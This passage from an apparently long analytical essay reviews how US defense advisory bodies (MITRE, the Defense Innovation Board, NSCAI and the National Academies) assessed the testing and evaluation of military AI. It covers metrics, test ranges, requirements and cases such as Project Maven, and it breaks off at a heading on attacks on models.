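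Some parts of the DoD had begun to build test tools. The Test Resource Management Center had added AI to its research on test technology. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the DoD set up to speed its adoption of AI, was funding test tools and a shared computing environment in which the services could train and test models. U.S. Special Operations Command was trying short development cycles in which programmers worked closely with the troops who would use the software. Most of the attention had gone to programs that recognize objects, such as Project Maven, and to AI assistants for soldiers. Many other AI projects had few test tools or none.

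MITRE also expected DoD testers to know less about a model than the people who built it. A neural network, the kind of model used for most image recognition, contains millions of internal numbers, and only an expert can investigate why it made a mistake. DARPA was funding research on explanations for non-experts, but MITRE found that existing methods gave approximations without much intuitive detail. This puts a tester in a weak position with a contractor, who may be the only one able to tell whether a failure was a fluke.

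### The missing tools and their causes

MITRE found that the DoD's infrastructure and processes were "not yet equipped" to handle AI and its testing across the department. In particular, it said the DoD lacked tools for validating models. Ordinary software tools could do much of the verification, but they could not show whether a learned model was suitable for its purpose.

MITRE explained the shortage using technology readiness levels, which rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research up to a proof of concept in a laboratory. At levels 4 to 6, engineers demonstrate the technology and build a prototype that works in relevant conditions. At levels 7 to 9, they turn the prototype into something troops can use. Many DoD projects reach level 6 and then fail to get through the purchasing system, a gap known as the "valley of death".

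MITRE gave three causes. The DoD had invested too little in tools for testing AI, it had funded little early research at levels 1 to 3, and the services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense needed to coordinate to avoid paying for the same work twice. The lack of early research does not fit well under the heading of a valley of death, the gap between prototype and purchase, because closing that gap would not help a test method that nobody had invented. MITRE had therefore found a shortage of new ideas as well as a shortage of ways to deliver them.

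The shortage of ideas was more serious for validation, where the science was weakest. MITRE reported that no organization in the Office of the Secretary of Defense seemed to have a program dedicated to early-stage test technology for AI. DARPA was studying explanation, and the Test Resource Management Center had started at level 3. The service laboratories did some work on testing while developing their own AI, so the gap was in dedicated, central research. MITRE gave no budget figures and named no weapon that had suffered from the lack of tools, which makes the size of the problem hard to judge.

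Its three recommendations were all for the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

| MITRE's recommendation | Parts |
|---|---|
| Sign agreements that divide the work on AI testing among the office's organizations | Create a complete path for test tools from level 1 to level 9, with separate organizations that have the authority and money for development and acquisition. Establish formal ties with the services' test commands and program offices to get tools from level 7 to level 9, and let the needs of those programs guide earlier research. |
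| Invest more in the early science of AI testing | Fund a program at levels 1 to 3 on validation, for example at DARPA or the Test Resource Management Center. Pay for sets of data with known correct answers for real military problems. Develop test technology for AI that does more than classify, such as assistants. |
| Use commercial infrastructure and practices | Give the JAIC, the Test Resource Management Center, the operational test director and others the resources for a modern, central test environment. Agree on data standards and test practices with the services and industry. Require new test tools to fit the commercial process of continuous integration, in which engineers test and release software in small, frequent steps. |

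The recommendation on early science follows most directly from the findings, and officials could act on it by creating a budget line. The data sets with known answers would also have been useful at once, since a tester with independent pictures does not have to rely on the contractor's. The requirement to follow commercial practice is less complete. By MITRE's account, companies finish that process by trying their models in live use, which MITRE had ruled out for soldiers. It expected simulation to fill some of the gap but did not specify what evidence should replace the live trial.

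### What the board itself recommended

The Defense Innovation Board made twelve recommendations of its own. Numbers 6 to 9 bear most directly on testing.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Requested action |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Under secretary for research and engineering | Invest in research that makes the results of AI systems easier to reproduce |
| 7 | Under secretary for research and engineering | Explore how to create benchmarks for the performance of AI systems, including comparisons with people |
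| 8 | DoD, led by the Office of Developmental Test and Evaluation | Use or improve existing test procedures and, where necessary, create new infrastructure for AI, following the board's 2019 study of software |
| 9 | JAIC | Classify the DoD's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that low-risk uses of mature technology can move quickly and others receive more scrutiny |

The Defense Innovation Board assigned each of these recommendations to a named office, an improvement on the Defense Science Board's appeal to "the DoD test and evaluation community" three years earlier, but gave none a deadline or a cost. Under Recommendation 7, an official need only "explore" benchmarks, which might take no more than a single meeting. The board wanted testing to cover a system's whole life, but Recommendation 8 puts the developmental testers in charge, and the board did not explain what the operational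 test director should do.

The board did not include MITRE's more detailed proposals among its twelve recommendations, but a footnote to Recommendation 8 refers readers to them in Appendix IV. An official could therefore have carried out all twelve recommendations without funding the early-stage research program.

### A "robust foundation" that was not equipped

The board opened Appendix IV by calling the DoD's existing test infrastructure a "robust foundation" for future changes. Eleven pages later, MITRE found that current infrastructure and processes were not equipped for AI. Different authors wrote the two passages, but that does not fully explain the conflict, because the board itself, in its chapter on the principles, had found traditional techniques insufficient for some systems and suggested that the ranges might be inadequate. In the shorter report, the board wrote that AI's "unique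 characteristics and fragilities" called for new approaches, then compared the challenges of testing AI to those of other large, complex systems that the DoD had fielded safely.

Both descriptions can be true because they concern different things. The DoD had test organizations, experienced staff, ranges and laws that protect independent testing, all of which a new agency would take decades to build, but it lacked methods and tools for testing learning systems. The board's favorite example of the DoD's engineering culture was the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had traveled more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident that harmed people or marine life. That record is good evidence that the DoD can be careful with a dangerous machine, but weak evidence about testing software that may change every month, because reactors are not retrained as learning systems are.

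The mixed message made it easier to do little. Recommendation 8 was that the DoD use "or" improve its existing procedures and build something new only "where necessary", so anyone who thought those procedures were a robust foundation could comply by using them unchanged.

### The study that was due in December 2020

The board soon returned to testing. The agenda for its public meeting on June 23, 2020, included a recommendation on testing autonomous systems, according to Liang (2020), in *Defense Innovation Board to discuss autonomous systems, COVID-19*. The Department of Defense (2020) canceled the meeting and said it would reschedule it. Doubleday (2020), in *Defense Innovation Board to discuss autonomous systems, software in rescheduled meeting*, reported that the board would debate and vote on the recommendation at the new meeting on September 15.

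By then the subject had grown from one recommendation into a study. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Adopts AI Testing, Digital Workforce Recruitment Resolutions* (2020) reported that no proven methods existed for testing nondeterministic AI, which it used to mean AI that is less predictable and more adaptable. Strictly, "nondeterministic" describes only software that can respond differently to the same input, which excludes many image classifiers with fixed weights. Nextgov's broader meaning covers far more systems and makes the claim harder to check.

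The members spent much of the discussion on uncertainty. Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, divided it into uncertainty about a system's function, its inputs and its outputs. Engineers testing a robotic truck, for instance, may not know exactly what rule its software has learned, what roads the truck will meet, or which of several routes counts as correct. These problems need different tests, so the division could have helped the DoD decide which methods to develop. Missy Cummings, an expert on people and automation, used Tesla's self-driving car to explain the difficulties. Richard Murray contrasted a fighter aircraft, which has physical limits, with cyberspace, whose boundaries are hard to understand, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020). His comparison suggests that the "well-defined domain of use" in the 2019 principles would be hardest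 to achieve for software with no physical body.

It is unclear what the board formally decided that day. Nextgov reported that it adopted a resolution urging the DoD to develop its own test methods as soon as possible rather than wait for others to do so. The resolution also warned that without more training and a range of test programs, the department would have difficulty even assessing its current processes. The board's minutes record a discussion of testing, but the only vote they record is on a separate report about remote work. Inside Defense described the work on testing as preliminary. Even if the board did adopt the resolution, the test methods still had to be developed.

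The subcommittee in charge of the testing study hoped to finish two reports by December 2020, one with background and one with recommendations, according to Nextgov. Michael McQuade, who led the subcommittee, told the meeting that he hoped to present a paper at the next public session. Neither report appears to have come out. *Defense Innovation Board Products*, a list kept by the merged Science, Technology and Innovation Board, includes no study of AI testing. The list also omits the 2019 principles, so it is weak evidence that the reports were never published.

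On January 30, 2021, the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, suspended the work of the DoD's advisory boards while he reviewed their usefulness. His memo, *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), ended the service of all the innovation board's members by February 16. Pentagon officials cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine said Austin was concerned partly about a rush of late appointments under the Trump administration. Nothing suggests that he objected to the study of testing.

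The suspension probably explains why nobody finished the reports, because it removed everyone who was working on them. It cannot explain why they missed their December date, since it came a month later. The board had already lost four members in September, including Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had led it during the principles study. Nearly a year after the suspension, Austin had allowed the Defense Science Board to restart but not the innovation board. He nominated Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, to lead the innovation board in February 2022, according to FedScoop's *Michael Bloomberg nominated to lead Defense Innovation Board* (2022).

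The new members did not have to resume the old study. Under Austin's memo, board work generally required written terms of reference, so someone in the DoD would have had to request the testing study again. By July 2024 the renewed board had published six studies, all at Austin's direction, according to a speaker at a board meeting (Defense Innovation Board, 2024).

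## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021

According to Chinascope's *Expert Group Issued Artificial Intelligence Report*, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 through the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets military policy. Its 15 members advised the President and Congress, and their work extended beyond the DoD. Eric Schmidt, who had led the Defense Innovation Board during its study of AI principles, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman.

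Like the DoD's boards, the commission could not give orders, but it could draft laws for the legislators who had asked for its advice. It published three sets of recommendations in 2020 rather than waiting for its final report. At a March 2021 hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Representative James Langevin credited the first set with 13 provisions of the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act. Most of those provisions concerned the AI workforce.

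The commissioners unanimously approved the final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report has 16 chapters, plus "Blueprints for Action" with more detailed steps. Its main message for the DoD was to field AI quickly, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. Chapter 7 covers how to tell whether the AI works.

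Several members of the commission came from companies that sell AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google abstained from Chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Chapter 2 matters for testing because it proposed the digital infrastructure that NSCAI expected simulated test ranges to depend on.

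### What "justified confidence" means

In Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI warned that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The Defense Science Board had made a similar point about trust in 2016. NSCAI added that confidence must rest on evidence. It took the phrase "justified confidence" from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard for systems and software, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". Under the standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger those grounds must be.

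Suppose a company demonstrates a mine-clearing robot three times, and it finds the buried mine each time. A robot that missed half of all mines would pass all three demonstrations one time in eight, though a colonel watching may feel confident. If the robot finds 59 mines out of 59 in varied soil, she can be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 95 percent of mines in such soil, since a worse robot would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing so well. A robot that finds 95 percent of mines leaves, on average, one in a field of 20. The colonel might accept that if engineers will sweep the field again with hand detectors, but not if troops will walk straight across it.

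NSCAI left it to the people in charge of using AI to decide "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence". According to its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), it may be reasonable in combat to use a system that offers an immediate advantage but might fail. In other cases, a commander may want the highest assurance before putting lives at risk.

This is more realistic than a single pass mark for every system. But the draft has no method for working out how much evidence a given danger requires, which testers need to know to plan their tests. Without such a method, a commander under pressure could accept almost any amount of evidence as sufficient.

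### The diagnosis in Chapter 7

NSCAI found that AI systems are often "brittle" near the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to predict. People and ordinary software have limits too, but NSCAI noted that there is less science on why, when and how AI fails. A classifier might find tanks reliably in clear air and light mist, then miss most of them when the mist thickens slightly. A tester who tried only the first two conditions would not see the drop. For testers, this unpredictability is the most important part of the finding, because more tests of the usual kind will not help much if nobody knows which conditions to try.

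The commission also wrote that agencies lacked common metrics for judging whether an AI system would perform as intended. Such metrics are hard to agree on partly because a classifier can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or missing a real target. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them tanks. Its classifier finds 9 of the tanks but also labels 20 trucks as tanks. The contractor can truthfully report that the classifier labeled 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, or about 98 percent. An artillery officer could reply that only 9 of the 29 vehicles it labeled as tanks were tanks, or about 31 percent. If one program reports the first kind of figure and another reports the second, the DoD cannot tell which has the better software.

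The result also depends on how much the officer trusts the classifier. NSCAI wrote that people trust machines too much or too little depending on the context, and that it is hard to measure how well people and AI perform together. An officer who accepts all 29 warnings may order fire on 20 trucks, while one who no longer trusts the classifier may ignore 9 tanks.

NSCAI wanted national security laboratories to study human-machine teams by staying in continuous contact with the eventual users and running experiments with them. The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force had also wanted designers to consider the operator and machine together. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, lists human-machine teaming among the areas where testing will be critical.

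NSCAI concluded that the testing used for older systems is "not sufficient" to show that AI will perform as intended. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives the sentence with "inefficient" instead, which is a milder criticism because an inefficient test can still give the right answer. NSCAI presented the lack of common metrics as a result of insufficient testing, but it is at least as likely to be a cause, because testers cannot show that a system is good enough until someone has decided what to measure.

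### How new the testing would have to be

The commission's boldest claim about testing was that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed". The January draft of the chapter makes the same claim but names no weapon or program for which the old tests had proved inadequate. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners drew on briefings, some of them classified, and on meetings with people who develop and use AI, so they may have known of cases they could not publish.

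NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), a memo from July 2020, explains the reasoning more fully. One reason was the DoD's familiar habit of testing late in development. It is also hard to be sure how an AI system will behave in unfamiliar places or unanticipated uses, so it needs validation for each use and regular re-evaluation. Data in the field also drift away from laboratory test data. Finally, AI methods and uses are so diverse that the test methods must be diverse too, and many of these still need substantial research.

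Most of these reasons support testing earlier, more often and under more conditions. That would greatly change schedules and budgets, but testers could do much of it with methods they already have. NSCAI wanted the DoD to adopt generally accepted industry methods where they fit. The lack of a science of when AI fails better supports the phrase "entirely new", because changing the schedule can't supply that science. The National Academies later advised that new test designs for AI keep the core engineering principles used for other systems, which suggests that "entirely new" was too strong.

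The July 2020 memo is also inconsistent about the kind of AI the DoD would test. In one footnote, NSCAI expected the department to start with narrow AI for defined uses, and thought the department was unlikely to let individual systems learn on their own in safety-critical tasks. Two footnotes later, NSCAI described AI systems as typically "dynamically changing over the course of their operation". The Defense Innovation Board had already found that models that keep learning in use need different checks from frozen models, which don't. If the DoD mostly buys frozen models, as NSCAI expected, it can adapt more of its existing testing practice.

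NSCAI suggested that the DoD might update its AI systems the way Tesla does. Tesla collects data from its customers' cars, updates its models in a controlled environment and sends out the new version only after testing it. This avoids the problem of a machine that changes in the field, but it works best with a lot of data. If 500,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, a carmaker can collect data from 15 million miles of driving daily. Fifty Army trucks, each also driving 30 miles a day, would need about 27 years to cover 15 million miles. They would also have to send their data home, which is harder in a war, when an enemy may jam radio links or use them to find the trucks.

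### The four-part recommendation to the DoD

The final recommendation to the DoD has four parts. The "sweeping package" in the January draft had only three of them, and NSCAI later added the fourth, reform of requirements. All four draw on the July 2020 memo, which is more specific about who should act.

| Part of the 2021 recommendation | Version in the July 2020 memo |
|---|---|
| A framework and culture of continuous testing | The Secretary of Defense appoints and funds a lead entity, which finishes a joint framework within six months of receiving the task |
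| Test tools that are easier to obtain across the DoD | A lead entity plans and oversees a shared set of tools, and outside research centers test commercial AI |
| Live, virtual and constructive test ranges for AI | The shared tools include virtual environments and ways to blend them with live tests |
| A restructured process for setting requirements | The testing framework includes a process for writing requirements that testers can check |

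NSCAI's 2020 framework had eight elements, including quality standards for training and test data, measures of how well a system resists attack, and rules on when a new use or environment requires another evaluation. Testing would start with the AI component and work outward to the whole system, its operators and the mission. The DoD would have a common core of tests for similar products, such as programs that find objects in overhead images, so that it could compare them and find a replacement if an enemy compromised one. This would address the lack of common metrics, since every contractor would have to report the same measures.

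NSCAI set a six-month deadline for the framework, whereas the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board had set none for their testing recommendations. But the six months would begin only when the secretary assigned the task, and NSCAI set no deadline for assigning it. NSCAI also did not name the lead entity, asking only for one with suitable expertise and authority. The operational test director, the under secretary for research and engineering and the JAIC could all have claimed the job, and the commission left the choice to the secretary.

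The shared tools would include simulations, artificial data, instruments that show what an AI component is doing, and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular machines. NSCAI found that the services' laboratories struggled to set up and maintain test equipment because their funding came from individual projects. When a project ends, there may be no money to pay the technician who keeps the simulator running. The commission also warned that much of the DoD's test community lacked the technical expertise to build this capability. The department would have to hire or train people to run the shared tools, which would delay their use.

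For commercial products, NSCAI proposed test beds at federally funded research centers, university laboratories with long-term defense contracts, or other contractors. Staff there would pick representative military tasks, try existing products on them, and report what no company yet offered. This would give the DoD evidence from someone other than the seller. But the main purpose was to find products the military could use immediately, so the test beds would be more useful for choosing what to buy than for checking a system over twenty years of service.

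In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a flight simulator. In a constructive test, the people are simulated too, so a computer can supply an entire enemy battalion. Testers can combine all three. A real drone might fly over an empty valley while a computer adds tanks to its video and a second crew flies a simulated drone beside it. The Army could then test the classifier against 200 tanks without gathering real ones. The test would still use a real drone engine, radio and crew, which matters because tests based only on models or simulations do not legally count as operational testing. The weak point is the artificial video, because the classifier will score too well if the added tanks look cleaner than real ones.

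NSCAI expected the shared tools to support two efforts already under way: the Test Resource Management Center's planned range for autonomy and AI, and the JAIC's common computing environment. NSCAI was therefore partly asking the DoD to speed up existing work.

The last part of the recommendation, reforming requirements, may be the most useful. A requirement such as "identify tanks with 95 percent accuracy" cannot be tested properly, because the score depends on which pictures the tester chooses. A better one might require the classifier to find 90 percent of tanks within three kilometers in daylight, measured separately over desert and snow, with no more than one false alarm for every 50 other vehicles. A tester can plan a test from that, and a contractor cannot meet it with a test set made up mostly of desert pictures.

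NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) proposed making the under secretary for research and engineering co-chair of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military panel that reviews requirements. The commission wanted the council to hear more about new technology and did not present the change as a testing reform. But the under secretary also sets policy for developmental testing, so the change could have given someone responsible for testing a part in deciding what a system must do.

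### Standards, monitoring and Responsible AI leads

NSCAI assigned the creation of common measures to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST was to work with companies, universities and other agencies to provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and tools for judging AI models, their data and training environments, and their predicted results. The DoD would still have to choose its own thresholds. For example, NIST could settle how to count a false alarm, but the DoD would have to decide how many an artillery unit can tolerate.

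The commission also wanted a full-time, senior Responsible AI lead in every department or agency critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services. At the time, only the DoD had a dedicated lead, and employees elsewhere usually did the work voluntarily and part-time. The leads would run training, advise on policy, coordinate with other agencies and shape the rules for buying AI. Those rules could help testers if they required contracts to include access to data and models. NSCAI did not propose that the leads approve test plans or block a release, so a program manager could proceed despite a lead's objections.

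Other proposals would reduce the harm when testing misses a fault. NSCAI wanted AI components to check the data they receive and pass on, and agencies to monitor systems in use. It warned that monitoring equipment can give spies or saboteurs a way in. It also suggested exploring labels that state the narrow task for which developers designed and tested a system. Documentation would state when a new setting requires retesting or retraining. These labels resemble the "domain of use" in the Defense Innovation Board's principles, and it would be just as hard to tell when a system had left the setting on its label.

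### Autonomous weapons in Chapter 4

In Chapter 4 of the January draft, on autonomous weapons, NSCAI was much more positive about the DoD's existing procedures. It judged that they can ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable autonomous weapons and uses them lawfully. But in Chapter 7, it wrote that the testing of older systems could not give sufficient assurance about AI.

The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the procedures in Chapter 4 include much more than tests. Lawyers review each new weapon and advise commanders on its use. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, senior officials had to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive also required further testing after a change to the weapon's operating state. Such rules can force an official to stop and ask for evidence,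 but testers cannot supply it if they have no good way to find where a system fails. A footnote in Chapter 4 refers readers to Chapter 7 on the need to keep investing in testing, which weakens NSCAI's claim that existing procedures were enough.

NSCAI also warned that autonomous systems on opposing sides may interact in untested ways and escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. Testing in one country cannot remove this danger, because American testers can simulate an enemy drone but will rarely have its actual software. NSCAI wanted the United States and its allies to set common standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. It opposed a global ban, partly because no country could verify that others were complying. The contents list in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* has a Blueprint for every chapter of the final report except the one on these weapons.

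### Draft laws and the House hearing

The commission's power to draft laws had done little for testing in 2020. The July memo included draft legislation for several proposals, but not for the three testing recommendations, which called on the DoD to act. The closest proposal asked Congress to raise the $6 million cap on each infrastructure project at defense laboratories, so that they could build test beds, among other things. A higher cap would have let laboratory directors spend more on testing without requiring them to.

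At the House hearing on March 12, 2021, Langevin counted more than 100 recommendations in the final report, over 50 of them within the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction. None of the subcommittee leaders' four opening statements discussed the testing proposals. Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on Langevin's subcommittee, warned of China's progress and said that the DoD "must be willing to take on risk". Glenn Grothman, another Republican, wanted Congress to examine the drawbacks of AI as well as the benefits before authorizing spending that he expected to reach billions of dollars.

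Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, said it would spend six months working with the White House, Congress and the JAIC to carry out its main recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commissioners would focus on getting specific proposals into the next defense authorization act.

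## The National Academies in 2023 and the Defense Science Board in 2024

Two later reviews offered a chance to see what a decade of advice had changed. In 2023 a National Academies committee reported on how the Department of the Air Force tests AI. In August 2024 the Defense Science Board reported on testing across the DoD, with AI as one subject among many.

Air Force Materiel Command and the 96th Test Wing, which tests weapons at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, requested the Academies' study, according to the National Academies. They wanted to know whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI rigorously under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The committee also had to compare the Air Force's methods with companies', consider how attacks and operating conditions can corrupt AI, and suggest research that might help.

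May Casterline of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University led the committee. Its members included Robin Murphy, who had helped lead the Defense Science Board's 2012 task force, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the JAIC's first director. The committee began work in April 2022, visited Eglin, and gathered evidence until early 2023. Much of the evidence was testimony from testers about their own work. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), for example, records a discussion of cyber testing at a June 2022 workshop.

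The committee had few finished systems to study. Research budgets paid for 74 of the Air Force's 80 AI projects in April 2021, according to GAO figures cited by the National Academies. The committee knew of no major Air Force program that had acquired modern AI through the standard process, though it could not rule out classified ones. Its claim that the existing test process fails for AI was therefore still largely a prediction, as the 2012 task force's warnings had been.

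### AI beside seventy years of flight tests

The Air Force founded its test center in 1951, partly to reduce aircraft accidents. The center's wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California now flies more than 1,900 test missions a year. According to the National Academies, crews trust a new aircraft from the start because of the testers' record, and they learn its limits from classes, simulators and training flights. A manual can give the maximum speed for flying with a certain bomb under the wing, but nobody can yet specify how much mist a tank classifier can tolerate.

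The committee found no comparable discipline for AI. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, buying and maintaining it (Finding 3-2), and the operational test director had not published formal DoD-wide guidance on AI (Finding 3-3). An official from the director's office told the committee that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equivalents yet. Individual projects tested carefully, and most followed sound commercial practice, but each made up its own procedure, so two offices could both report that a classifier had passed and mean different things. The members stressed that the difficulty is common across federal agencies, Federal News Network reported.

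The committee followed an imaginary AI system through the existing process to show where the process fails. It generously assumed that labeled data exist, the requirements are reasonable, and the testers have the computers they need. The system passes its tests and goes to an operational unit, but nobody there is trained to monitor the model, retrain it or certify a new version. If a squadron notices that its classifier misses vehicles under a new type of camouflage net, it can complain, but it cannot fix the model or show that a fix is safe.

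This argument is convincing because it also applies to frozen software. Camouflage, for example, can change while the classifier stays the same. The committee was less consistent about whether systems learn in the field. In its summary, it describes fielded systems that change continually as they learn, but in a later chapter it acknowledges that most current models do not learn by themselves after deployment. In the same chapter, it traces much of the unpredictability to the inputs, which sensor noise, missing data and faulty equipment can alter. Scientists do not understand well how a model will respond to such inputs.

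### What the committee recommended

The study contains 15 numbered findings and 18 recommendations. These bear most directly on testing:

| Recommendation | Problem | Requested action |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | The Air Force has no standard way to measure how well people and AI work together | Develop such measures and use them from design through service |
| 3-2 | AI has no clear boundary between developmental and operational testing | Integrate testing into design, deployment and maintenance |
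| 4-1 | Nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs has enough authority to change AI testing across the department | Appoint a general or senior civilian as AI testing "champion" |
| 4-4 | The Air Force is unprepared for attacks on AI | Establish red teams for AI and test against the threats they find |
| 4-5 | The Air Force does not manage its data well enough for AI | Invest in data collection, storage, computing and simulators |
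| 4-7 | Nobody knows how many people have AI testing skills | Count them, train more, and move experts into testing |
| 5-1 | Defenses against attacks can reduce normal performance | Fund research on the trade-off |

None of the 18 recommendations sets a deadline or a cost. The committee said that AI testing needs much greater investment than earlier testing had received. It expected Air Force leaders to underestimate the cost and asked them to update their own analysis of their needs. The DoD's central AI office, the CDAO, had already studied the supply of and demand for AI test facilities, and concluded mainly that nobody had an evidence-based account of the gap between the two.

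Some earlier advice had produced results. The JAIC had set up a testing directorate, and its successor, the CDAO, had published guides, built test software, and arranged a purchasing agreement that gave agencies access to commercial AI testers. MITRE had found a shortage of testing tools in 2019. The committee urged the Air Force to use the CDAO's products rather than wait for the operational test director's guidance.

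#### Data and the commercial comparison

The National Academies wrote that a model's capability depends on the data its developers use to create it. Testers therefore have to examine the data as well as the model. NVIDIA's engineers, who develop software for self-driving cars, told the committee that they ask whether data are sound and complete. Sound data contain only examples of inputs the model could receive. Complete data include every kind of example that could affect safety. A tester can check whether a picture is sound by looking at it, but to certify that the data are complete, the tester would have to know everything that might matter, including camouflage that an enemy has not yet invented.

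NVIDIA assumes that every AI component will sometimes fail, and that no known formal method can prove one correct. Adding a second neural network helps less than multiplying the two failure rates would imply, because both networks can fail for the same reason. If each network misses a pedestrian in 1 case in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss in 1 case in a million. But if a low sun makes both networks miss the pedestrian in 1 case in 10,000, they will fail together at least 100 times as often. NVIDIA's alternative is to pair a neural network with rule-based software and let a separate module choose between their answers. Multiplying the failure rates of these two parts is reasonable only if engineers can show that they do not share causes of failure.

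The committee concluded that the Air Force cannot simply buy a system for retraining models. Commercial products usually depend on a fast, constant connection to large computers, which a unit may not have in a war. Some units might have to retrain and test models themselves, then send the changes back later. Two squadrons could then fly with different versions of the same classifier, and a test of one version would not cover the other.

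NVIDIA employed one of the committee's leaders and supplied the chapter's diagrams of commercial practice. It also sells computers for training models, so it benefits if customers retrain often. Its engineering advice may still be right, but the comparison with industry relies heavily on one company.

#### The senior official and the testers

The committee's proposed champion would report to the Secretary of the Air Force and have authority over AI testing throughout the department. In 2022 the Air Force had already made the commander of Eglin's 96th Operations Group its chief of AI testing, in addition to his existing job. The committee welcomed this but found that he lacked the authority to make changes on the scale needed.

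The committee's precedent for a champion was an earlier Academies study of experimentation in the Air Force. The service's chief of staff put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge of experimentation, and she set up a group that still exists. The committee called this a great success. But the chief of staff had chartered both that group and a related council before the earlier study was finished, so he may have wanted the change anyway. The example is better evidence that a champion can work when the chief of staff already agrees than that the Academies can persuade a reluctant chief.

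The National Academies committee expected that the Air Force would be unable to build an AI testing workforce fast enough to meet demand over the next five years. As a partial remedy, it proposed surveying everyone's skills, moving people with the right ones into testing, and keeping them out of unrelated jobs. It also wanted to place some AI testers in operational units. The committee saw value in most of the existing test culture but wanted a more risk-tolerant approach to AI, and it admitted that it had no set method for changing a culture.

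### From synthetic radar to drone video

The Air Force's Global Synthetic Weather Radar is a good example of how AI was tested in practice. It combines lightning data, satellite images and numerical weather models to estimate what a weather radar would show in places that have none, such as the middle of an ocean. According to the National Academies, MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it from earlier work for the Federal Aviation Administration and tested it extensively with weather data from around the world. The laboratory had to adjust and retrain the software for different regions.

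The laboratory then transferred the software to a company, NextGen Federal Systems, which first ran it unchanged and used the laboratory's version as a reference. Engineers can, for example, give both versions data from the same storm and check that they show the same rain. The two organizations also scanned the code for defects, made it comply with the DoD's security rules, and wrote tests for its parts and the connections between them. They put the data and training process on an Air Force platform so that the company could reproduce the laboratory's results. Experts in weather and machine learning were involved throughout, and the system reached initial operating capability.

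Most of the tests that the committee describes in any detail are verification, which checks that two versions of the software match. If both show rain over a dry part of the ocean, they will match and both be wrong. Validation is harder because the system is meant for places with no radar to check it against. Testers could withhold the readings from a region that does have radar and see how well the software reproduces them, but results for storms over Kansas may not hold for storms over the Pacific. The committee gives no accuracy figures, describes no operational test with forecasters, and gives no rule for how much testing a retrained version needs. It used the case to show that AI projects need continuing expert help and new data for new regions, which the case does support.

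The committee gave more detail on the testing of Project Maven, a DoD-wide project that began in 2017 and used AI to find objects in drone video. The Air Force added some of Maven's software to one of its intelligence systems that was already in service. Maven's first team had no experience in testing AI, so it relied on outsiders such as the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The testers withheld some data from the companies that supplied the models, so those companies could not tune their products to the test.

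Among other things, the testers measured how closely a model's box around an object matched the correct box. Suppose each box covers 40 square meters of ground and they overlap by 30. Together they cover 50 square meters, so the score is 30/50, or 0.6. The model has detected the object if testers count any score above 0.5 as a hit, but not if they require 0.7. Maven's staff translated such numbers into terms that made sense to the software's users.

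In 2019 or 2020, Maven's testers found that an updated model performed worse than the version already in use, though every earlier update had improved performance. They repeated the test with more data and got the same result. The users needed the update immediately, but the team decided to wait rather than assume that the test was at fault. The team then discovered that the supplier had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had not tested the new version enough. The supplier corrected and retrained the model, and Maven fielded it after another test.

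Independent testers with their own data caught a real fault before it reached users, which is the kind of evidence the Defense Science Board lacked in 2016. But this is only one case, with no figures for how much performance fell, and Shanahan, a committee member, had directed Maven. The project also had no formal performance requirements, so acceptance depended mainly on the Maven team and the users agreeing that a model was good enough. That can work when the users understand the software, but it gives little protection if both groups are eager to have the model.

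Despite that weakness, the National Academies recommended Maven's approach to requirements. Maven's staff had searched the DoD's database of approved military needs for one that their software could meet, which avoided the long process of writing a new one. They then wrote measures that testers could check. The committee warned that a narrow requirement might lead the DoD to discard a system that tested better than expected, but that a vague one could let a contractor deliver something users did not want. It trusted continuous discussion between developers, testers and users to prevent this.

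### Attacks on the model

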